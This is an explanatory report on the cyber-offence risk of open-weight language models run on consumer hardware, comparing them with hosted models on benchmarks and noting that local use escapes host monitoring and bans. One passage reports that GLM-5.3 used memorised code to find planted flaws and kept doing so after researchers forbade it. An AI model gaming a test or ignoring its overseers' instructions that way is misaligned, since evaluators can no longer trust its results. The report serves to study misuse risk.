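# Small language models run locally as offensive cyber tools: the misuse risk of open weights on consumer hardware

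## What is a locally run language model, and how does it differ from a hosted one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including computer code, by predicting one small piece of text (a token) after another. Most people use a hosted model, which they reach through a website or an app and which runs in a data centre controlled by its developer or another company. Some developers also publish their models as files that anyone can download and run on their own computer, if it is powerful enough. A local model is one that someone runs on hardware they control.

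Security specialists care about the difference because people can use the skill of finding software flaws either to fix software or to attack it. A company that hosts a model can watch for customers who use it to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and cut them off. Nobody can do this when the model is a file on the user's own computer. How much that matters in practice depends a good deal on which models can run on which machines, and this is mostly determined by memory.

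### Parameters, memory and quantization

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. Training on enormous quantities of text sets their values, and the program uses them in multiplications and additions to produce an answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, classifies models by who can access their parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters stay private, and people can use it only through an interface that the developer controls. A developer can release an open-weight model and still keep the training data and code secret.

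To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the parameters in fast memory, usually that of a graphics card. A byte has eight bits, so a first estimate is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format for publishing models, it needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, a top gaming card, has 32 GB according to its specification. The research group Epoch AI, which uses this card as its yardstick for consumer hardware, put its price at under $2,500. The 16-bit version of the model does not fit on the card, but at 4 bits per parameter the model needs only 13.5 GB and fits easily.

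Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits. In one simple 4-bit scheme, the software divides the parameters into blocks of 32 and stores one scaling factor *s* for each block. It then replaces every parameter with a whole number *q* between −8 and 7, the sixteen values that four bits can express. When the model runs, the software uses *s* × *q* in place of the original number. The rounding reduces quality somewhat. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) measured this loss for an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Across five general benchmarks, the 16-bit original averaged 69.5 points, while a good 4-bit version averaged 69.2 in a file 71% smaller. The most compressed 3-bit version averaged 65.5, and its score on multi-step arithmetic problems fell from 77.6 to 68.3. Kurt tested a single model and no security tasks, so these results are only a rough guide to how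 quantization affects hacking ability.

The formula gives a minimum, because scaling factors also take up memory and engineers usually leave some parts of a model at higher precision. NVIDIA (2026) publishes a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B that needs about 2.5 times less memory than the original, although the formula predicts four times less. It takes up roughly 22 GB, which still fits in the card's 32 GB, and its scores on nine benchmarks were all within half a point of the 8-bit version's. The model-sharing site Hugging Face counted 1.57 million downloads of it in a month, though some people may have downloaded it more than once. The text in progress also needs memory, and longer text needs more. At NVIDIA's ratio, a model with 40 billion parameters would fill the card, so about 40 billion is a sensible ceiling for a "small" model, meaning one that fits on a single consumer graphics card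 or laptop. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on making local models more reliable, puts the limit for ordinary laptops and phones much lower, at a few billion parameters.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, is at the other end of the range. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* catalogue entry gives it 744 billion parameters. At 4 bits that is 372 GB, more than eleven times what the gaming card holds, and the 4-bit package that NVIDIA distributes takes 433 GB. The catalogue also lists "40B active parameters", which can mislead readers about how much memory the model needs. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on its predecessor, explains that the design splits much of the model into 256 "experts" and uses only 40 billion parameters to produce any one token. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may use different experts and the machine has to keep them all ready.

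### Three classes of model, and why open does not mean local

Press coverage often conflates three kinds of language model. Hosted frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, are the most capable, and their developers keep the weights private. Large open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, are free to download but need a server with several data-centre graphics cards. Small models, such as Qwen3.6-27B, run on a gaming PC or a good laptop. Findings about one class do not carry over to another. For example, AISI reported that leading open-weight models trailed hosted ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests, but the strongest open model it had tested was GLM-5.2, which is too large to fit on any gaming graphics card.

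"Open" and "local" are also different properties. Zhipu sells access to GLM-5.2 as a service, and other companies can host the same weights. AISI calculated the cost of its tests from the developers' advertised prices, but did not run the models on the developers' own services. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to investigate a break-in, which counts as local use even though it did not involve a consumer machine. A third party that hosts an open model can keep records or turn customers away, but it controls only its own service, and a customer it turns away can still get the weights elsewhere.

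### What a host can do about misuse

A hosting company has several safeguards at its disposal, and most of them work only because every request passes through its machines.

| Safeguard | How it works | Does it need control of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | No. The training travels with the weights, though people who hold them can often reverse it |
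| Classifiers | Separate programs scan requests and answers and block suspicious ones | Yes. A local user need not run them |
| Identity checks | The host decides who may use which model, and for what | Yes |
| Logging and monitoring | The host keeps records, and investigators search them for misuse | Yes |
| Account bans | The host cuts off a customer | Yes |
| Correction and withdrawal | The host patches the model, restores an older version or switches it off | Yes. Downloaded copies keep working |

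OpenAI combines several of these. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and classifiers that monitor for suspicious activity. OpenAI added identity checks because the wording of a request often does not reveal its purpose. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone preparing an attack. For its later model GPT-5.5, OpenAI set up three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, verified defenders get looser ones for work such as analysing malware, and a special version for authorised offensive testing requires even stronger verification.

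Logging lets a company find misuse that got past its filters. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators look for suspicious activity, identify who is behind it where they can, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the classifiers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These bans show that a host can catch attackers, but also that hundreds of them got some use out of a hosted model first. Nobody could compile such a list for local models, so evidence about their misuse has to come from elsewhere.

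Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether their developer can withdraw them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

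A host can also hold a model back from the start. In September 2026 Google kept Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the general public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Governments can also order a host to disable a model, but such an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch, over a disputed way to bypass their safeguards, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

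### The stages of an attack, and who carries it out

A cyberattack is a chain of different tasks. The attacker studies the target and prepares tools, for instance by writing malware. They then gain initial access through a deceptive email (phishing), a stolen password or an exploit. Once inside, they look for valid accounts and other machines, gain administrator rights (privilege escalation) and move from one machine to the next (lateral movement). They usually have to complete these steps before they can achieve their goal, such as copying data out, encrypting it for ransom or destroying it. Defenders catalogue the methods for each stage in a public database called MITRE ATT&CK.

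Attackers use AI much more often in some stages of an attack than in others. Of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's analysis, 560 (67%) used Claude for preparation such as writing malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Over the year, the use of AI shifted from breaking into networks towards working inside them. The late stages are hard partly because they are long. One of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing, starts at initial access and has 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. To complete the range, a model has to work as an agent, taking a series of actions towards a goal, inside a "harness" of software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Writing one convincing phishing email requires far less, so a model's ability to do that is little evidence that it can carry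 out the rest of an attack.

How much a model helps also depends on who uses it. Researchers call the improvement over working without the model "uplift". They call the risk that a release adds, beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models, its "marginal risk". A novice may know some programming but little about security, and it is still unclear whether a model can supply the missing knowledge. A skilled criminal already has this knowledge and would mainly gain speed and volume. A state group has its own experts and can pay for servers, so the memory limit of a gaming card hardly constrains it.

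All three appear among the people who misuse hosted models. CyberScoop highlighted three examples from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The three kinds of attacker may be getting harder to tell apart. In the earlier set of 832 accounts, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The dangerous ones differed in how they organised the work, using software that let the model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. All of this evidence comes from one company's observations of its own customers, so it leaves out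 attackers who use only local models.

### Why people run models locally

Most reasons for running a model at home or in the office are unrelated to crime. Free programs such as LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp have made it fairly simple, and an online community has grown up around the practice. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments from that community's main Reddit forum, written between March 2023 and January 2025. Members wanted privacy, reliability and low running costs. Some also disliked the content filters of commercial services and wanted models that would write horror stories or erotica.

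Running a model locally can help keep sensitive data private. One forum member who used a model in therapy work needed to keep patients' information on the premises. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an AI interviewer for social science that used local models partly to protect what participants confided. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, recommends local models to people who investigate computer break-ins, because the evidence never leaves the building and commercial filters cannot block the work. Local use does not guarantee confidentiality, which also depends on how the software stores prompts and separates its users, as *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) shows. The head of a fraud-prevention company told IT Brew, in *'Local' AI options assist threat actors and defenders*, that an offline model keeps a bank's code in-house but also lets a criminal ask suspicious questions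 undetected.

Running a model locally saves money for some uses but not for others. A frontier model can cost $50 per million tokens of output, according to *HARISSA*. One member of the Reddit forum calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. But another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

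A downloaded model also doesn't depend on a provider and stays as it is. A provider can change a hosted model without notice or retire it, which breaks people's software and, as *Can AI interview?* points out, can make one half of a study's interviews differ from the other. Customers of Fable 5 lost access to it after three days. However, local models are less convenient, since Lee and colleagues found that newcomers struggled with installation, and their answers are worse. A small model's mistakes tend to be on complex questions that call for specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

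## How far do open-weight models trail hosted ones in cyber capability?

Researchers usually give the distance between open-weight and hosted models in months. They run both kinds on the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and subtract the dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or better score

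AISI applied this to hacking in July 2026, using GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. On short tasks, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released 131 days earlier, on 5 February. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released 204 days earlier, on 24 November 2025. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results and is not a margin of error. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

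### How AISI ran its tests

Each of the short tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include results from older models. Of the 70, it rates 18 as solvable by someone technical who knows little about security, 25 as suitable for an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with up to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI averaged the success rates.

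GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, though the expert-level comparison uses only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open-weight model from China, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A token limit could distort these comparisons if some models benefit more than others from longer runs. When AISI repeated the test on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

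The long test was the 32-step cyber range, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI gives this comparison less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

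The open models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. Measuring the gap in months leaves out these price differences. But DeepSeek's $1.19 run also got less far into the network than the $85 run, so the run prices don't compare the cost of equal progress.

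AISI's ranges have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network, but it affects open and closed models alike and so should matter less for the lag. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result, which would make the lag look larger than it is.

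### The American assessment of the same model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 in the same weeks with largely different tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, a closed model, which is a lag of four months. The agreement between the two institutes is good reason to trust the result.

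CAISI combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they were not all tested on the same tasks. On this scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If a model has even odds of solving a task (50%), a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one (91%).

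The scores behind the estimate, in per cent, show how much the distance depends on the task:

| Test in CAISI's assessment | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in public software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
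| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; non-public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws and gives partial credit for 16 milestones, from triggering a flaw to making the program run code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as much as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, but about four fifths as much on the hacking puzzles. The top models also change order, with Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but behind it on the puzzles.

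CAISI measured the American models with their outer filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The lag therefore compares GLM-5.2 with hosted models' unfiltered capability, some of which a host may not make available to a stranger. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't framed as malicious. For an attacker whom no host trusts, the practical lag may be well under four months.

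### When the clock stops

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in cyber looks longer. In October 2026, the best open model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rated it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 162. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

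OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, roughly six to seven months before mid-October. But Zhipu had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, two weeks before it published the weights, and measuring from the announcement gives a lag of only about four to five months. AISI measures the lag at release, and by that measure GLM-5.3 was no further behind than GLM-5.2 had been.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model had not changed. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, so a lag means little without the date it was measured.

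| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Its release |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | Its release |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Its release |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Its release |
| Mantell and Stewart, cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
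| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months, then 3 | Its release, then 3 December |

### Why the general lag is shorter

Epoch AI also keeps an index of general ability, on which open models look closer to hosted ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about seven points. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months and eight points, averaged over the period since January. The two point gaps are not directly comparable, because Epoch likened the seven points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its later table puts those two models less than three points apart.

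The figures of four months and six to seven months differ partly because they were calculated differently. The May figure is an average over several months, while the October figure describes a single model two months after its announcement. The October figure also comes after closed models' leap in hacking ability in April.

The measured gap also depends on which subjects are tested. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% in CAISI's tests and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. A test that every leading model nearly completes can't show how far apart they are, and an average that includes such tests will make the gap look small. On exploit writing, models still score well below the maximum. The lag also exceeds the general average in at least one skill besides hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a web page that collects the group's estimates, puts it at about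 seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

An open model can, though, lag less in cyber than it does overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber and six overall. It also judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for coding, a category in which it includes cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are now tuning their open models for such work. How far a model lags in a subject depends partly on what its developers train it for.

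### Public tests, private tests and memory

Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that the agency wrote. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than six points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but by 36 points on PortBench.

Fixing a reported bug is a smaller job than rewriting a whole program, which may explain some of the discrepancy between the two tests. Another likely cause is that models have seen public material in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular investigated this by planting flaws in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. The transcripts showed that the model had rebuilt the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers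 examined. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. In a separate test, the researchers forbade the model to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so anyway.

Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. Memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models, so it makes the lag look shorter only if open models rely on it more, which nobody has shown for hacking tests. Memorization could have affected CAISI's result, because both of its main cyber benchmarks are public, but AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model using AISI's own tasks.

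Developers' own figures should be read with more caution, because developers choose which tests to publish. Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. According to Axios, that beat two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed both of them on ExploitBench. By these figures, it had caught up with the hosted models at finding vulnerabilities but not at exploiting them.

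### A steady lag and a widening gap

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, but the model it matched predates those jumps. Its four-month lag may therefore overstate how much open models have gained on hosted ones since 2025.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the best closed models reach a score *F*(*t*) at time *t*, and open models follow with a constant lag *L*. The best open score is then *F*(*t* − *L*), and the gap in ability is

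gap = *F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − *L*)

If closed models improve by *r* points a month and open models lag by *L* months, the gap in scores is *r* × *L*. Doubling *r* therefore doubles the gap for the same lag. If closed models improve in a jump instead, the gap appears at once and lasts until an open model makes the same jump. In CAISI's table, the gap on ExploitBench is the difference between 21.4% and 57.2%.

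Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, showed how much of the gap remained. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the best American models:

| Result in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the 32-step range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
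| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier that month, so differences of two or three points mean little. The last row is more informative. A score of 32% represents progress through the early milestones, but Kimi K3 never reached the final one, which gives an attacker control of the program.

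Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps on the range in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its place on the combined scale is based only on ExploitBench, and they did not give its lag in months.

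Kimi K3 shows why a general index is a poor substitute for hacking tests. Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 95 days before Moonshot's 27 July deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, so the two models were about level on general ability. But Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 40.7%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain the weakness in exploits, though this remains a conjecture.

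The gap in exploit writing soon narrowed. According to Zhipu's release page, *GLM-5.3*, the new model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests, and Zhipu wrote that its cyber ability had grown faster than the company expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found its exploit-writing ability more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

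Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with the April jump depends on the measure. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it has, because it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months before they wrote. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had restricted access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities would spread. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in October, six months after the closed model appeared, so by that measure the lag had passed six months and was still growing. Analysts can calculate a final lag only for levels that open models have already reached, which necessarily excludes the most recent jumps. AISI says its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag does not predict how long open models will take to repeat the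 April results.

Closed models had meanwhile improved again. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 171, eleven points above GLM-5.3. As Raschka points out, developers may also have had stronger private models before they released anything, in which case the true gap would be larger than any of these estimates.

An open-weight model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on the software and networks it is used against, and the existence of a better closed model does not make those safer. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

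### These are server models

None of the cyber results above come from a model that fits on a consumer machine. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre graphics cards, and GLM-5.3 needs about as much memory because it has the same base model. Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Even at 4 bits each, those parameters would take up 1,400 GB, the memory of 44 gaming cards.

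The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to people who own or rent servers, or who pay a company that does. That includes governments, businesses and criminals with a little money, since a long run costs $46. For someone with a gaming PC, the relevant lag is the time until a small model reaches the same level. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this takes a year or less, but for general ability rather than hacking.

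## How soon does that capability fit on a consumer computer?

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that small open models took about 6 to 12 months to match the general ability of the best models of any kind. It worked out how large a model NVIDIA's top gaming card could hold, then compared the best open models below that size with the best models overall.

The size limit comes from a sum:

memory needed = parameters + text in progress + software overhead

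A parameter stored at 4 bits takes up about 0.54 bytes, including scaling factors. Epoch allowed roughly 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of context and 2 GB for overhead. That leaves 15 GB for parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090, so Epoch set the limit for that card at 28 billion parameters. For the newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, it set the limit at 40 billion.

| Measure | What it captures | Average lag of small models |
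|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes for the answer they prefer | 12.4 months |

For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the small models' best scores over time and another to the frontier models', then averaged the distance between the lines. As an example of the gap, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier, scored 75%.

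The four figures are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Small models were a full year behind the frontier on LM Arena, the only measure without fixed questions and answers. That fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. But small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

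*How far behind are open models?* provides similar evidence for open models of all sizes, comparing them with closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

### Why the lags should not be added

Epoch measured the lag of 6 to 12 months for small models that fit on a gaming card against the frontier itself. Adding it to the lag of open models behind hosted ones would therefore count the same delay twice. For example, if the best large open model is four months behind the frontier and the best small one is eight, the small model is only four months behind the large one.

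The open-weight lag is a minimum for small open models, because the best of them cannot be ahead of the best open model of any size. Small open models therefore trailed in hacking by at least the lag that Epoch AI measured in October 2026.

### The lag in 2026

Small models have kept up since Epoch's study. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low reasoning. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier, but this is only a rough measure of the lag, since the small models were already out by the time of the comparison and GPT-5 also had a higher reasoning setting.

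The next jump was larger. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). GLM-5.2 was two months old and has nearly 28 times as many parameters. CAISI had found GLM-5.2's general ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. If Qwen3.8 27B is about as good as GLM-5.2, it was roughly eight months behind the frontier, well inside the range that Epoch found a year earlier.

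### How fast models shrink

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measures how small a model can be and still reach a given score, using results for more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. Puri, of the research organisation RAND, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. To limit the influence of a few unusually small models, Puri took the 25th percentile of size among the models that beat a given score. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

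The highest average on the leaderboard was 52%, so 35% was a modest standard. The paper is dated January 2026, but according to Epoch, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the "past year" in Puri's abstract was mostly 2024.

A study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* found a similar rate for 51 open models on five benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk by the founder of a company that helps people run models locally, cites its result as a "densing law": the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves every three and a half months. If a task needs *N*₀ parameters today, then after *t* months it needs

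*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(−*t*/3.5)

This is about an elevenfold reduction over twelve months. The study tested base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants or agents, so its rate may not hold for long hacking tasks.

The computation needed has fallen more slowly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps mark-ups low, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year. One likely reason computation has fallen more slowly is that newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a smaller model takes up less memory but doesn't save as much computation.

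### Why small models improve

Hardware explains only part of the progress. The gaming card's memory grew from 24 to 32 GB between the two generations in Epoch's study, but the most expensive MacBook Pro had a maximum of 128 GB in both May 2024 and May 2026, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). Over those two years, the best open model that would run on it went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

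Quantization let about four times as many parameters fit into the same memory. This gain is mostly one-time because quality drops noticeably below 4 bits, as Kurt's test showed.

Most of the rest comes from training. Osman credits better data, better training recipes and more post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can have a large effect by itself. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, trained on the output of its own 671-billion-parameter model, R1, that scored 62%.

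The clearest evidence that hacking ability can rise without more parameters is GLM-5.3, which shares its base with GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did," Zhipu wrote, in a line that the newsletter Interconnects quotes in its article *GLM-5.3*. The extra training used more varied tasks and more computing power. Zhipu's release page, *GLM-5.3*, gives the results:

| Zhipu's tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
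|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in two hours, of 869 tasks) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 |

During training, Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company did not intend the much larger rise in the model's ability to exploit them. Interconnects argues that distillation, or training on another model's answers, was not the main cause, because a company cannot copy the practice environments and machinery for this kind of training from those answers.

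The result contradicts the reassuring idea that hacking ability grows only with model size. It does not show that the same training would work as well on a model small enough for a gaming card. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 was already strong at programming before the extra training began. Progress in small models' coding suggests that it might. Osman reports that Qwen3.6-27B overtook a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, and credits additional post-training. Alibaba's published figures show the smaller model ahead on some coding tests but behind on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

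### What small models still lack

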